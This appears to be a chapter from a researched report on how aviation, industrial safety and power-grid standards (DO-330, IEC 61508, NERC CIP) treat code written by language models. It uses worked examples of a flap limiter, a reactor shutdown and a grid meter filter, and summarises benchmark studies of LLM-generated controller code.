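The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could add an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
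| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and the team drops other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains why criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 for the most critical software. DO-178C uses several checks as successive filters, and a criterion 2 tool removes one of them. To use invented rates, suppose that review catches 50% of faults, static analysis 20%, and tests 90%, all independently. Of 100 faults, four get through. That rises to eight if the team drops the review and 40 if it drops the tests. A tool that justifies dropping the tests has to be very good at finding the faults the tests would have caught.

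Higher levels require more evidence. At TQL-5, the main task is to define what the user needs from the tool and show that the tool provides it. From TQL-4 upward, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, including functions the user doesn't need, and somebody must verify that the tool meets them. The higher levels resemble DO-178C itself, with reviews of the tool's design and code. DO-330 also requires tests of how the tool responds to abnormal conditions, to prevent wrong output when something fails.

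A company has to state in the certification plan it sends to the regulator whether a tool needs qualification, at what level, and why. The decision to leave a tool's output unchecked is therefore itself escalated to the regulator, near the start of the project.

Other industries can use DO-330 too, provided that each sets its own criteria. Industrial safety standards have their own tool classes, and one such standard, ISO 22440, which is still a draft, has an appendix on qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

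### A Level B function, checked and unchecked

In a hypothetical example, a function stops an aircraft's flaps from extending at speeds where the air could damage them. The safety assessment puts the function at Level B. An engineer gives a language model the requirements, including a limit of 200 knots, and the model writes 15 lines of code.

In the first version of the project, the team verifies everything. A second engineer compares the code with the requirements and the design. A static analyser checks it against the coding standard. Testers write tests from the requirements, without relying on the code, and include speeds just below, at and just above 200 knots. A coverage tool confirms that the tests run every statement and take every decision both ways. The team traces each line to a requirement.

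The model that wrote the code needs no qualification, because the team has not skipped or reduced any check on its output. The static analyser and the coverage tool need qualification if nobody repeats their work. Both fall under criterion 3, so TQL-5 is enough.

In the second version, the team decides the model is reliable enough to justify skipping the code review and most of the tests. The model now falls under criterion 1, and at Level B it must be qualified to TQL-2. The team must obtain or produce requirements that describe all of the model's functions, a verified design, tests of the model against those requirements and evidence about how it fails. If the model's developer won't supply these, DO-330 allows the user to fill the gaps, but a customer of a commercial AI service has no access to most of the information needed to do so.

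A team could also keep a human author and use a language model as the reviewer. If the model replaces only the human review, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the team also drops some tests because the model found no faults, criterion 2 applies and the model needs TQL-4. These requirements are lower than for a model that writes code, because a reviewer can miss a fault but can't add one. They are still stricter than Meta's for the AI reviewer in RADAR. Meta judges that reviewer mainly by how many incidents and reverts follow, while DO-330 would require the team to specify in advance what the reviewer must detect and then show that it does.

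Even full verification can miss a fault if the requirements are incomplete. Suppose the airspeed sensor reports zero when it fails. The code could treat this as slow flight and let the flaps extend at 300 knots. If no requirement covers a failed sensor, the code can meet every requirement and reach full decision coverage despite this fault. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but an experienced one might ask what the sensor does when it fails. A team that hands coding to a model should make sure someone still asks that question.

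### Can a language model be qualified?

Three objections suggest that it can't: its output varies, developers replace it often, and nobody has specified what it should do.

Variable output is the easiest to deal with. A company that runs its own copy of a model can fix the version, turn off random sampling and control the hardware, so that the same prompt nearly always gives the same code. This lets a team repeat a result and investigate it, but it doesn't make the code right, and a slightly different prompt may still give very different code.

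The main problem with frequent replacement is cost. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) discuss this problem in *ESBMC* for a tool that lacks the unpredictability of language models. ESBMC uses mathematical logic to search programs for faults, and each release that changes its capabilities may need qualification again. If qualifying a language model costs $5 million and lets a company skip $2,000 of checking on each function, the company has to produce 2,500 functions to break even. A conventional code generator might stay in use for ten years, but a company that wants the latest language model may have only a few months to produce that many. It could keep an old model instead, but it would forgo the improvements in newer ones.

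The most serious objection is the lack of a specification. Engineers can test a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, against the definition of the programming language. A general-purpose language model accepts any request in ordinary English, and no document defines the right output for each one. Its developers can't list all its functions either, because they trained it rather than designing each ability. The FAA's roadmap makes a similar point about AI on board aircraft, noting that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

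Ordinary test coverage would also reveal little about the model. The program that runs a language model mostly repeats the same arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, so a few prompts could execute nearly every statement in the program and show almost nothing about what code the model will write for the next prompt.

A current general-purpose model seems unlikely to reach TQL-2. A narrow model that fills in a small set of templates might have a better chance, but a conventional code generator could probably do the same job and would be easier to qualify.

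The usual reply is that a language model doesn't need qualification if the team verifies everything it produces. EASA (2026) stated this principle for AI in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. According to EASA, tools used by approved organisations might not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes what the rules should do and is not a rule, but the principle closely matches what DO-178C already requires.

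The reply is right, so the three objections are no reason to ban language models from writing flight code. But a company that uses a model saves only the time it takes to write the code. It must still review and test the code and keep the required records, which for Level A software probably takes much longer.

The verification must also be independent in practice. As with the bank's payment code, a model that writes both the function and its tests may make the same mistake in both, so people should write the tests or at least review them against the original requirement.

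### Qualifying a checker instead

A company may be able to skip some of the checking without qualifying the language model. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied a similar problem for NASA with model checkers, complex programs that search for ways a system could break a stated rule. They investigated having the model checker write out a proof of its result, which a separate program could then check. A company would need to qualify only this proof checker, not the model checker.

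The same approach could work for a language model that writes code along with a proof that the code meets its requirements. A wrong proof would fail the check, however the model produced it. People would still have to confirm that the formal requirements match what they want, because a proof that the flaps stay retracted above 200 knots doesn't help if the safe limit is 180.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows how part of this works on automatically generated code. The project used static analysis and measured test coverage, then ran ESBMC to look for violations of safety properties. It left the sensor readings unspecified, so the search covered a whole range of inputs instead of a few picked by a tester. ESBMC unrolls a program's loops to a chosen depth and uses a solver to search for inputs that violate a property. Any it finds give the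 engineers a specific case to investigate. If it finds none, the result holds only up to that depth, unless a further proof extends it to every run.

Dantas and colleagues describe systems that already pair language models with ESBMC, for example to repair faulty code and check the repair. They helped develop ESBMC, so they have an interest in its success, but the division of work makes sense because the model can propose any change and a more predictable tool checks whether it is acceptable. In a certified project, ESBMC would itself need qualification if nobody verified its results.

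### How well language models follow the coding rules

One of the Level B checks compares the code with a coding standard. MISRA C++, a common choice, bans or restricts C++ features that easily lead to mistakes. In June 2025, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) tested whether free online models could follow MISRA C++.

Umer used the same prompt to ask ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot for C++ code for popular checksum algorithms, which detect corrupted data. The prompt specified that the code should comply fully with the MISRA C++ coding rules. The static analyser PC-lint Plus then checked each answer against the 2008 edition of those rules.

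| Model | Lines of code | Violations | Compiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the five complied. Together they broke the rules 155 times in 314 lines, about once every two lines. The most common violation, with 44 cases, was an automatic conversion between numbers that can be negative and numbers that can't, which can silently change a value. DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but did not compile.

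The totals make the code look worse than it was. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 16 came from two lines it wrote to try out the algorithms, including 12 from a list of eight numbers. Each violation also counts the same, whether it is a missing label on a constant or a conversion that could corrupt data.

Umer then named three commonly broken rules, one at a time, and asked the models to find and fix every violation in their own code. They fixed 42 of the 79 violations. ChatGPT fixed all nine of its violations, while Meta AI fixed only 10 of 30. Telling a model which rule it had broken therefore did not reliably get the code fixed.

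The study is small, with one task, one main prompt and one analyser, and newer models have replaced those it tested. It does not compare the models with human programmers, whose first drafts may break many of the same rules. The models also worked without the analyser, whereas a coding agent could run it, read the warnings and revise the code until none remained. The results are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

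The study's results are better evidence for keeping the check. PC-lint Plus found every violation in the study automatically, so a team that qualifies the analyser at TQL-5 or verifies its results doesn't need a person to search for violations by eye. Reviewers can then spend their time checking whether the function meets its requirements, which the MISRA rules don't address.

The study also shows a problem with hosted models. Umer had no control over updates, and the paper gives different versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in different places. That matters little in a quick comparison, but a team can't qualify a tool without knowing which version it used.

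### AI that writes code and AI that flies

All of this concerns a language model used on the ground. The aircraft carries ordinary code, which people can read, test and analyse before the first flight. AI on board the aircraft, such as a system that recognises a runway from camera images, poses a different problem because it produces its output during the flight, when nobody has time to verify it as a team verifies source code.

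A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE is writing a standard for that second case. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At an FAA meeting that month, the committee gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has since listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

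EASA's AI concept paper also deals largely with AI in operation. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, took comments until 12 August, and was still calling it a proposed issue in September. The draft adds guidance on further AI techniques and on advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

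A company that uses a language model to write the flap function doesn't have to wait for these documents, because DO-178C and DO-330 already cover that use. If the same model helps to build a neural network that recognises runways, the company can still review and test the ordinary code around the network. But it also needs evidence about how the trained network behaves in flight, which it can't get by reading the training code.

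## Industrial safety systems: integrity levels and who must assess the code

Refineries, factories and railways also run software whose failure could kill people. Most of their safety standards derive from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Process plants, machines, trains, nuclear plants and cars each have their own version, and medical devices have a related standard with separate safety classes. Like DO-178C, IEC 61508 requires more care where a failure would do more harm. It also requires a more independent assessor as the danger rises, first a separate person, then someone from a separate department, and finally someone from a separate organisation.

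### Safety functions and their levels

A safety function detects a dangerous situation and brings the equipment to a safe state. In a chemical plant, a controller might compare the pressure measured by a sensor in a reactor with a limit, and close a valve to cut off the feed when the pressure gets too high. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs in a repeating cycle called a scan.

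Many engineers objected when PLCs began to replace hard-wired relays in the 1980s, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They argued that software was harder to verify than wiring and too easy to change, and that its faults could stay hidden for a long time. IEC 61508 grew out of the industry's efforts to use PLCs safely despite these objections.

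Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, if that is less than once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour, if the function acts more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
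| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A SIL is assigned to a function, not to a controller or a file. If the same code serves a SIL 1 function and a SIL 3 function, all of it has to meet SIL 3 unless the company can show that a fault in one part can't affect the other. A coding agent that tidies up a shared module is therefore making a SIL 3 change, even if its task involved only the SIL 1 function.

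IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe a method for choosing a level. One of its example methods, the risk graph, takes into account how bad the worst likely outcome is, how often people are in the danger area, and whether they could escape. The typical version below assumes that the dangerous situation would arise only occasionally without the safety function. If it would arise often, the required level is one higher. Each company has to calibrate its own graph.

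| Worst likely outcome | People rarely present and able to escape | Often present or unable to escape, but not both | Often present and unable to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or one death | No SIL | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Several deaths | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Very many deaths | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The SIL is a category trigger, so it stays the same whether a person or an AI writes the code. But it depends on judgements, and small differences in those judgements have large effects. If a team decides that operators are rarely near the reactor and would have time to escape, the function drops from SIL 3 to SIL 1. The function is then allowed to fail a hundred times as often, and someone closer to the project can assess it at lower cost.

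### Why software has no failure rate

Hardware wears out, so engineers can measure how often a type of valve sticks and calculate the chance that it will stick when needed. A faulty program doesn't wear out but fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger the fault. Every copy has the same fault, so a second identical controller protects against a broken circuit but not against a bug.

EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024), a talk from the certification company UL Solutions, shows how long it would take to measure software's failure rate by running it. By the rule of three, a company would need 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years, to be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours, the strict end of SIL 1. Each higher level takes ten times as long as the one below it, and updating the software can invalidate the record.

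For a function that a plant seldom needs, the company would count demands instead of hours. It takes 3,000 demands without a failure to show that a SIL 3 shutdown fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A simulator might run these in a day, but the result would be valid only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones, including those with broken sensors.

The voting draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), acknowledges that there is generally no way to quantify the probability of failures caused by design mistakes. A company that has met all the standard's requirements may still claim that a function meets its target. The calculated failure rate behind a SIL 3 claim therefore comes from the hardware, and the software's contribution is in effect assumed to be negligible.

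The standard gives tables of techniques for each level instead of a failure rate. A team that doesn't use a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why. A strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many mix-ups between kinds of data, is highly recommended at every level. Static analysis of error-prone language features is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

Manufacturers turn some of these recommendations into automatic checks. Lundteigen describes a safety controller from ABB that engineers can program in Structured Text, a text-based language for PLCs. ABB allows Structured Text up to SIL 3 but bans loops. If a program breaks certain rules, the engineer must acknowledge a warning in ABB's engineering software. For more serious violations, the software blocks the program from being loaded into the controller.

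EL-Sayed complains that the standard's lists of techniques overlap and don't show which combination would be enough. According to the IEC draft, the requirements for avoiding such faults rest on industry's experience and judgement. That experience comes almost entirely from human programmers, and nobody has shown that the same techniques catch a language model's mistakes equally well.

### Who has to assess the code

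A functional safety assessment is an independent judgement of whether the work meets the standard. For the hazard analysis, installation and operation, the assessor's minimum independence depends on the possible consequences. For the design of the system and its software, it depends on the SIL, in a table that Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces. The two scales run in parallel:

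| Possible consequence | SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Separate person |
| Serious injury or one death | 2 | Separate person or separate department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Separate department or separate organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Separate organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the company should choose the more independent one if it has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is unusually complex or new. AI-written code could be a reason to do so. If the shutdown logic is conventional and only the way of writing it is new, the case for more independence is much stronger for 2,000 lines of code than for 20 that anybody can read.

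A separate person has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, a separate organisation needs its own management and resources but can belong to the same company. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even where the standard requires only a separate person. Intertek (2026), a certification company that sells these assessments, advises planning for independence from the start because adding it late can cause rework and delays.

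The assessor recommends accepting the system, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it. The assessor has much more power than an ordinary code reviewer but reads much less of the code. Lundteigen describes an assessment as spot checks of the main documents plus interviews. One or two people typically spend a few days preparing and a day or two on site. They can find out whether a competent person checked the code, but they will probably miss a wrong condition in it, so a company that lets an AI write safety code can't count on the assessor to replace the reviewer.

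The next edition will also set minimum levels of independence for verification and validation. For AI-written code, this could help more than a stricter assessment, because verification includes checking the code against its specification.

### Where an AI code generator fits

Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI because a trained system has no explicit specification, nobody can review it like conventional code, and it may behave unpredictably. These are reasons to keep AI out of the running safety system. But a shutdown program written by an AI is ordinary code with a written specification, and the standard treats the AI as a support tool.

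The 2010 edition has three classes of support tool:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the running code. Examples are text editors and tools for managing requirements.
- T2 tools help to test or verify the code. They can miss a fault but can't add one. Static analysers are an example.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the running code, directly or indirectly, so they can add a fault. Compilers are an example.

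An AI code generator is a T3 tool. If the same model only reviews code or writes tests, it is T2. If it drafts the safety requirements, it seems to be T1, which is a weakness in the scheme. EL-Sayed points out that the standard requires no qualification or risk analysis of T1 tools, even where their errors could affect safety. If a model omits from the requirements what should happen when a sensor fails, that omission can cause an accident even though the model wrote no code.

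For a T3 tool, a company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A general-purpose language model has no such specification, which is also the obstacle in aviation. Without that evidence, the company needs effective measures to control failures that faults in the tool could cause, which in practice means checking the generated code thoroughly. Each new version of a tool needs qualifying again.

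Aviation assigns a tool qualification level only when a team leaves the tool's output unverified, whereas a code generator is T3 however carefully people check its work. EL-Sayed also criticises the 2010 edition for not making its demands on tools proportional to the SIL. The new edition should fix this. In the draft scheme he presented, the confidence a company needs in a code generator, from 1 to 4, depends on the safety function's level and on how the company would catch the generator's errors:

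| How the company catches errors | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the generated code directly | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Checks something derived from it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Testing the compiled program would probably count as checking something derived from the code. At SIL 3, a team that only tests would then need confidence level 2, while a team that also compares the code with its specification would need level 1. A company using a language model could meet level 1, which mostly requires a plan for using the tool and proper user documentation. It could not meet level 3, because that requires a verified specification of the tool.

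### An AI-written shutdown, from hazard to assessor

In a hypothetical reactor, cooling fails once every five years. Unless something stops the feed, the vessel bursts and kills several operators, who are often nearby and would have no time to leave. The risk graph gives SIL 3 for this hazard.

The company can check this with a calculation that Lundteigen applies to a pressurised tank. If it tolerates such an accident at most once in 10,000 years, its protection has to make the accident 2,000 times rarer. If a shutdown is the only protection, it may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is within SIL 3. Adding a mechanical relief valve that fails 1 time in 20 would let the shutdown fail on 1 demand in 100, which is SIL 2. An assessor from the same department might then be enough. An independent safeguard reduces the scrutiny the code needs, as with Knight's trading limits.

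This company has no relief valve, so the function stays at SIL 3. Its engineers require the program to close the feed valve when at least two of three sensors read above 25 bar, count a failed sensor as a high reading, and keep the valve shut until an operator resets it. A language model writes this as a function block, a reusable unit of controller code, in 20 lines of Structured Text.

Suppose the model leaves out the reset. The valve closes at 25 bar, the pressure falls, and the valve opens again while the cooling is still broken. The static analyser finds nothing wrong, because the code breaks no language rule. A test that raises the pressure and checks that the valve closes also passes.

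Because the model is a T3 tool with no specification, the team has to control its faults in other ways. A second engineer checks the code against its specification, and a third writes tests from that specification without seeing the code. The test for the reset requirement lets the pressure drop again, and the valve opens when it should stay shut.

The assessor must come from at least a different department. The company has never used AI-written code in a safety function, so it hires an outside organisation. Lundteigen's sample checklist for assessors includes a check that outputs stay in their safe state until a reset. If the team had skipped that test, the assessor would have a good chance of noticing the missing evidence. In process plants, the assessment must happen before start-up.

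A year later, somebody asks a coding agent to raise the limit from 25 to 26 bar. The edit changes one character, so a rule based on the size of a change would not flag it. Under the standard, the team may have to return to the hazard analysis, because nobody has established that closing the valve at 26 bar still leaves enough time.

### How well language models write controller code

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often language models make mistakes in controller code. The researchers gave eight models 301 Structured Text tasks, nearly all function blocks. They ran each program alongside a reference version on the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84% of programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote code directly, they passed 87% of tasks whose reference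 program had up to 20 lines and 49% of those with more than 80.

Compiling is a useful check, and some generators do it automatically. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) describes one for Mitsubishi Electric's controllers that compiles its code in the chat window. But the reactor code would still compile without the reset, and a test that checked the outputs at the wrong moment could also miss the error. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, Chen and colleagues found that comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98, because their outputs were wrong earlier in the run but correct by the end.

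*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the generated programs to simulated equipment, such as conveyors and grippers. This catches programs that give the right commands in the right order but at the wrong time. One program told a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper was slow, the lift went up without the workpiece.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, which the researchers ran under 473 combinations of task and operating condition. Six models each wrote three programs per task, in one attempt and without tools. A run could complete its task and still violate a safety rule, for example by moving equipment when an interlock should have blocked it. GPT-5.5 did well until independent jobs had to share equipment, which is what makes a task hard in this benchmark:

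| Difficulty | Runs that completed the task | Safety violations, motion control | Safety violations, material handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 2% | 0% |
| Medium | 84% | 7% | 2% |
| Hard | 25% | 65% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues also tried four workflows that put GPT-5.5's code through extra checks, such as formal verification, but none brought consistent gains. In one case, the generated code waited for confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before releasing it, but the receiver could confirm only after the release, so the machine stopped permanently. The code passed its checks because the workflow had also generated the properties it was checked against, and these contained the same mistake.

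Tests that a model writes for its own code are still better than none. Chen and colleagues had models write several candidate programs, repair compilation errors and choose between the candidates using tests written in a separate session. This raised the pass rate from 75% to 83%. Using a separate session probably removes some mistakes shared by the code and its tests, but it does not provide the independence described in IEC 61508.

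The pass mark in such research can also be far too low for safety code. *SemaPLC* (2026) counts a function as a verified pass if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties checked. If the reactor's shutdown program were checked against five properties, it could fail to close the valve at high pressure and still pass if it met the other four. This threshold is reasonable for comparing code generators, but nobody should use it to accept a shutdown program.

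These results may understate what a company could achieve now. Stronger models have come out since, and a coding agent could run its program in a simulator and fix what went wrong. Safety functions also tend to be simpler than the hard tasks. On easy tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96% of motion-control runs and all material-handling runs, with no safety violations. However, by the rule of three, about 300 runs without a violation can show at best that violations occur in fewer than 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues also have not validated the simulated equipment against measurements from real machines.

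Most of the tasks resemble ordinary control code, which runs the plant from day to day and usually has no SIL. AI seems safer to use there because a separate safety function steps in if the control code fails, but this protection is sufficient only if emergencies are no more frequent than the SIL calculation assumes. If faults in AI-written control code made the reactor overheat twice a year instead of once in five years, a shutdown that fails 1 time in 2,000 would let the vessel burst once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the company tolerates. A plant that lets AI-written control code go live without review should therefore count how often its safety functions act, and escalate when the number rises.

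### What the next standards will say about AI

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on the general requirements and the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The software part has a new annex on support tools. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

The 2025 draft sorts AI into technology classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, so IEC 61508 applies to it directly. Class II covers AI that needs extra methods, and a company must also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not cover class III, for which no adequate methods are known. These classes concern AI that runs inside a safety function, so conventional code doesn't fall into them just because a language model wrote it.

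TS 22440 should also help with AI as a tool, but it isn't finished. It builds on ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which already covered the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. The second part of TS 22440 is also planned to cover verification, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The appendix on AI tools that ELISA described was still in draft in June. The new IEC 61508 could therefore come out before the document it relies on for AI.

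Railways may get guidance on AI tools sooner. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* summarises a 2026 draft amendment to the railway software standard, which covers validating the output of AI tools, keeping roles independent, and recording which model version a team used. The guidance is informative, so a supplier could comply with the standard without following it.

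## Power grids: impact ratings and change control

The security standards for North America's power grid grade computer systems largely by how much electricity depends on them, whereas a SIL reflects the harm that one process could do to people nearby. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and they become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI was in common use. They contain nothing for or against AI, as a February 2026 post on Energy Central, an industry site, points out. A utility therefore has to work out from general rules whether a person must approve an AI-written change.

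### Ratings by megawatts

CIP-002 covers systems whose failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes. The software that sends power plants their output targets is in scope, while a program that forecasts next month's demand usually isn't. An AI tool that an engineer uses in the office is normally out of scope too, but the code it writes comes into scope once somebody installs it on a control system.

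The utility then rates each system high, medium or low. These are the main criteria in the version in force, CIP-002-5.1a. (An interconnection is a large area whose grids run in step, such as the eastern half of the continent.)

| Rating | Control centres | Plants and grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| High | Centres that balance at least 3,000 MW of generation in one interconnection, oversee the reliability of a whole region, or run certain medium-rated plants and substations | None |
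| Medium | Other centres that balance or operate at least 1,500 MW in one interconnection; transmission operators' other centres | Plants of at least 1,500 MW at one site; substations at 500 kilovolts or more, and some smaller ones; systems that can automatically cut off at least 300 MW of demand |
| Low | All others in scope | All others in scope |

The 1,500 MW threshold equals the average power use of around 1.2 million American homes. The drafters based it on the largest reserves that grid operators keep ready for the sudden loss of a plant. The grid should be able to absorb a smaller loss, so severity rises sharply somewhere near the threshold.

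At a large plant, only systems that could affect 1,500 MW or more within 15 minutes are rated medium. If a 2,000 MW plant has four units with entirely separate controllers, each controller affects 500 MW and is rated low. The owner can therefore reduce the required scrutiny by separating the systems, which also limits the damage one bad change can do.

Most of the grid falls below these thresholds. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) quotes Willie Phillips, then FERC's chair, as saying that the "vast majority" of assets were low-impact and that their number would grow. NERC (2026) concluded in a January roadmap that most of the technology used to generate, transmit and balance power now lies outside the high and medium ratings.

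### Departures from the baseline

CIP-010 controls changes to systems rated high or medium. Under the version in force, CIP-010-4, a utility records a baseline for each system or group of systems, consisting of:

- the operating system or firmware;
- commercial and open-source software, with version numbers;
- custom software;
- open network ports;
- installed security patches.

An authorised person must approve and document any change that departs from this baseline. Before the change, staff identify the security controls it could affect, and afterwards they check that those controls still work. They update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the utility must also test the change before using it, where technically feasible, and look for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

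CIP-010-4 requires authorisation based on the category of change, with no exemption for small or low-risk changes. A script can apply much of this rule by comparing a system with its recorded baseline. But the standard doesn't require the person who authorises a change to read the code or to be independent of its author. An engineer with the right authority could ask an agent for a change and then authorise the result, which DORA's independence rule is meant to prevent at banks.

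The required tests are also limited to checking that the change hasn't weakened security controls such as passwords, malware protection and logging. CIP-010 doesn't cover whether the software still runs the grid correctly.

### One change at a control centre

In an invented example, a control centre balances 6,000 MW, so its systems are rated high impact. Its software sends power plants new targets every four seconds. One meter, on a line to a neighbouring grid, occasionally sends an absurd reading, and an engineer asks a coding agent to filter these out. The agent writes 12 lines that reject any reading more than 100 MW from the last accepted one and reuse that one instead.

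The filter works on isolated bad readings. But if the flow on the line really jumps from 500 to 650 MW and stays there, the program rejects 650, keeps 500, and then rejects every later reading for the same reason. The centre would run its plants on a figure 150 MW too low until the flow fell again or somebody noticed.

Under CIP-010-4, the filter is a new version of custom software, so it changes the baseline. Someone has to authorise it, and the utility has to test it before use. The tests show that it opens no new ports, doesn't change the login rules and doesn't interfere with logging, so it passes despite its fault, which is unrelated to security.

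Finding the fault would take a different test, such as replaying the meter readings from a day when a line failed. A sensible utility would run one anyway to avoid operating problems. It already needs a test environment or a safe way to test on the live system, so the extra cost is small.

### The same agent at a small plant

Now suppose the manufacturer of an 80 MW solar farm's controller uses the same agent to write a similar filter. The farm is rated low-impact, and its owner has no high- or medium-impact systems. CIP-010 doesn't apply, so the CIP standards don't require anyone to record a baseline, authorise the change or test it.

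The owner does have to meet the lighter requirements of CIP-003, which include controls on access to the site and its network. A new version, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. It adds controls on vendors' remote access. If the manufacturer installs the filter remotely, the owner must be able to detect the connection and cut it, but doesn't have to know what the manufacturer changed. In March, FERC (2026) approved a later version, CIP-003-11, with more controls on remote access. Ontario will enforce CIP-003-11 from July 2029, according to *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) from IESO, the province's grid operator.

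The light treatment is reasonable for one small plant. If a fault takes the farm offline for five hours at full output, it loses 400 megawatt-hours, worth $20,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour. If a review costs $150 and catches half of faults, the cost rule gives a threshold of 1.5%, close to the online shop's.

The risk is greater if the manufacturer sends the same update to 40 such farms on one sunny morning. Together they produce 3,200 MW, more than twice the medium-impact threshold for a single plant. If they all went offline, the lost electricity alone would be worth $800,000, which lowers the risk threshold to about 1 in 2,700. Losing that much generation at once could also exceed the grid's reserves and cause blackouts. Each farm still keeps its low impact rating because CIP-002 rates plants site by site.

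A control centre that operated all 40 farms in one interconnection would be rated medium, since it would control more than 1,500 MW. That protection depends on correct ratings. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, FERC's auditors found shared control centres rated low, and affiliates and vendors with combined control of several generators. A manufacturer that only distributes updates may not count as a control centre, though a faulty update from it could do as much damage.

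### What replaces the baseline in 2028

A new version of CIP-010 will drop the baseline as the trigger. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved it along with ten other revised standards. They take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Utilities can adopt them early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect. The first date was in about late November 2026, so a few utilities may already be using them.

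The revision accommodates virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a utility can create and delete in minutes, so a fixed record of what is installed on each server suits them badly. Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a utility must instead authorise changes that alter the behaviour of a security control, "as defined by the Responsible Entity". NERC's examples of changes that may do this include software updates, so a cautious utility could still include the meter filter, while another could leave it out by arguing that it alters no security control. The new trigger is therefore weaker than the old one for AI-written code that runs the grid but doesn't protect it.

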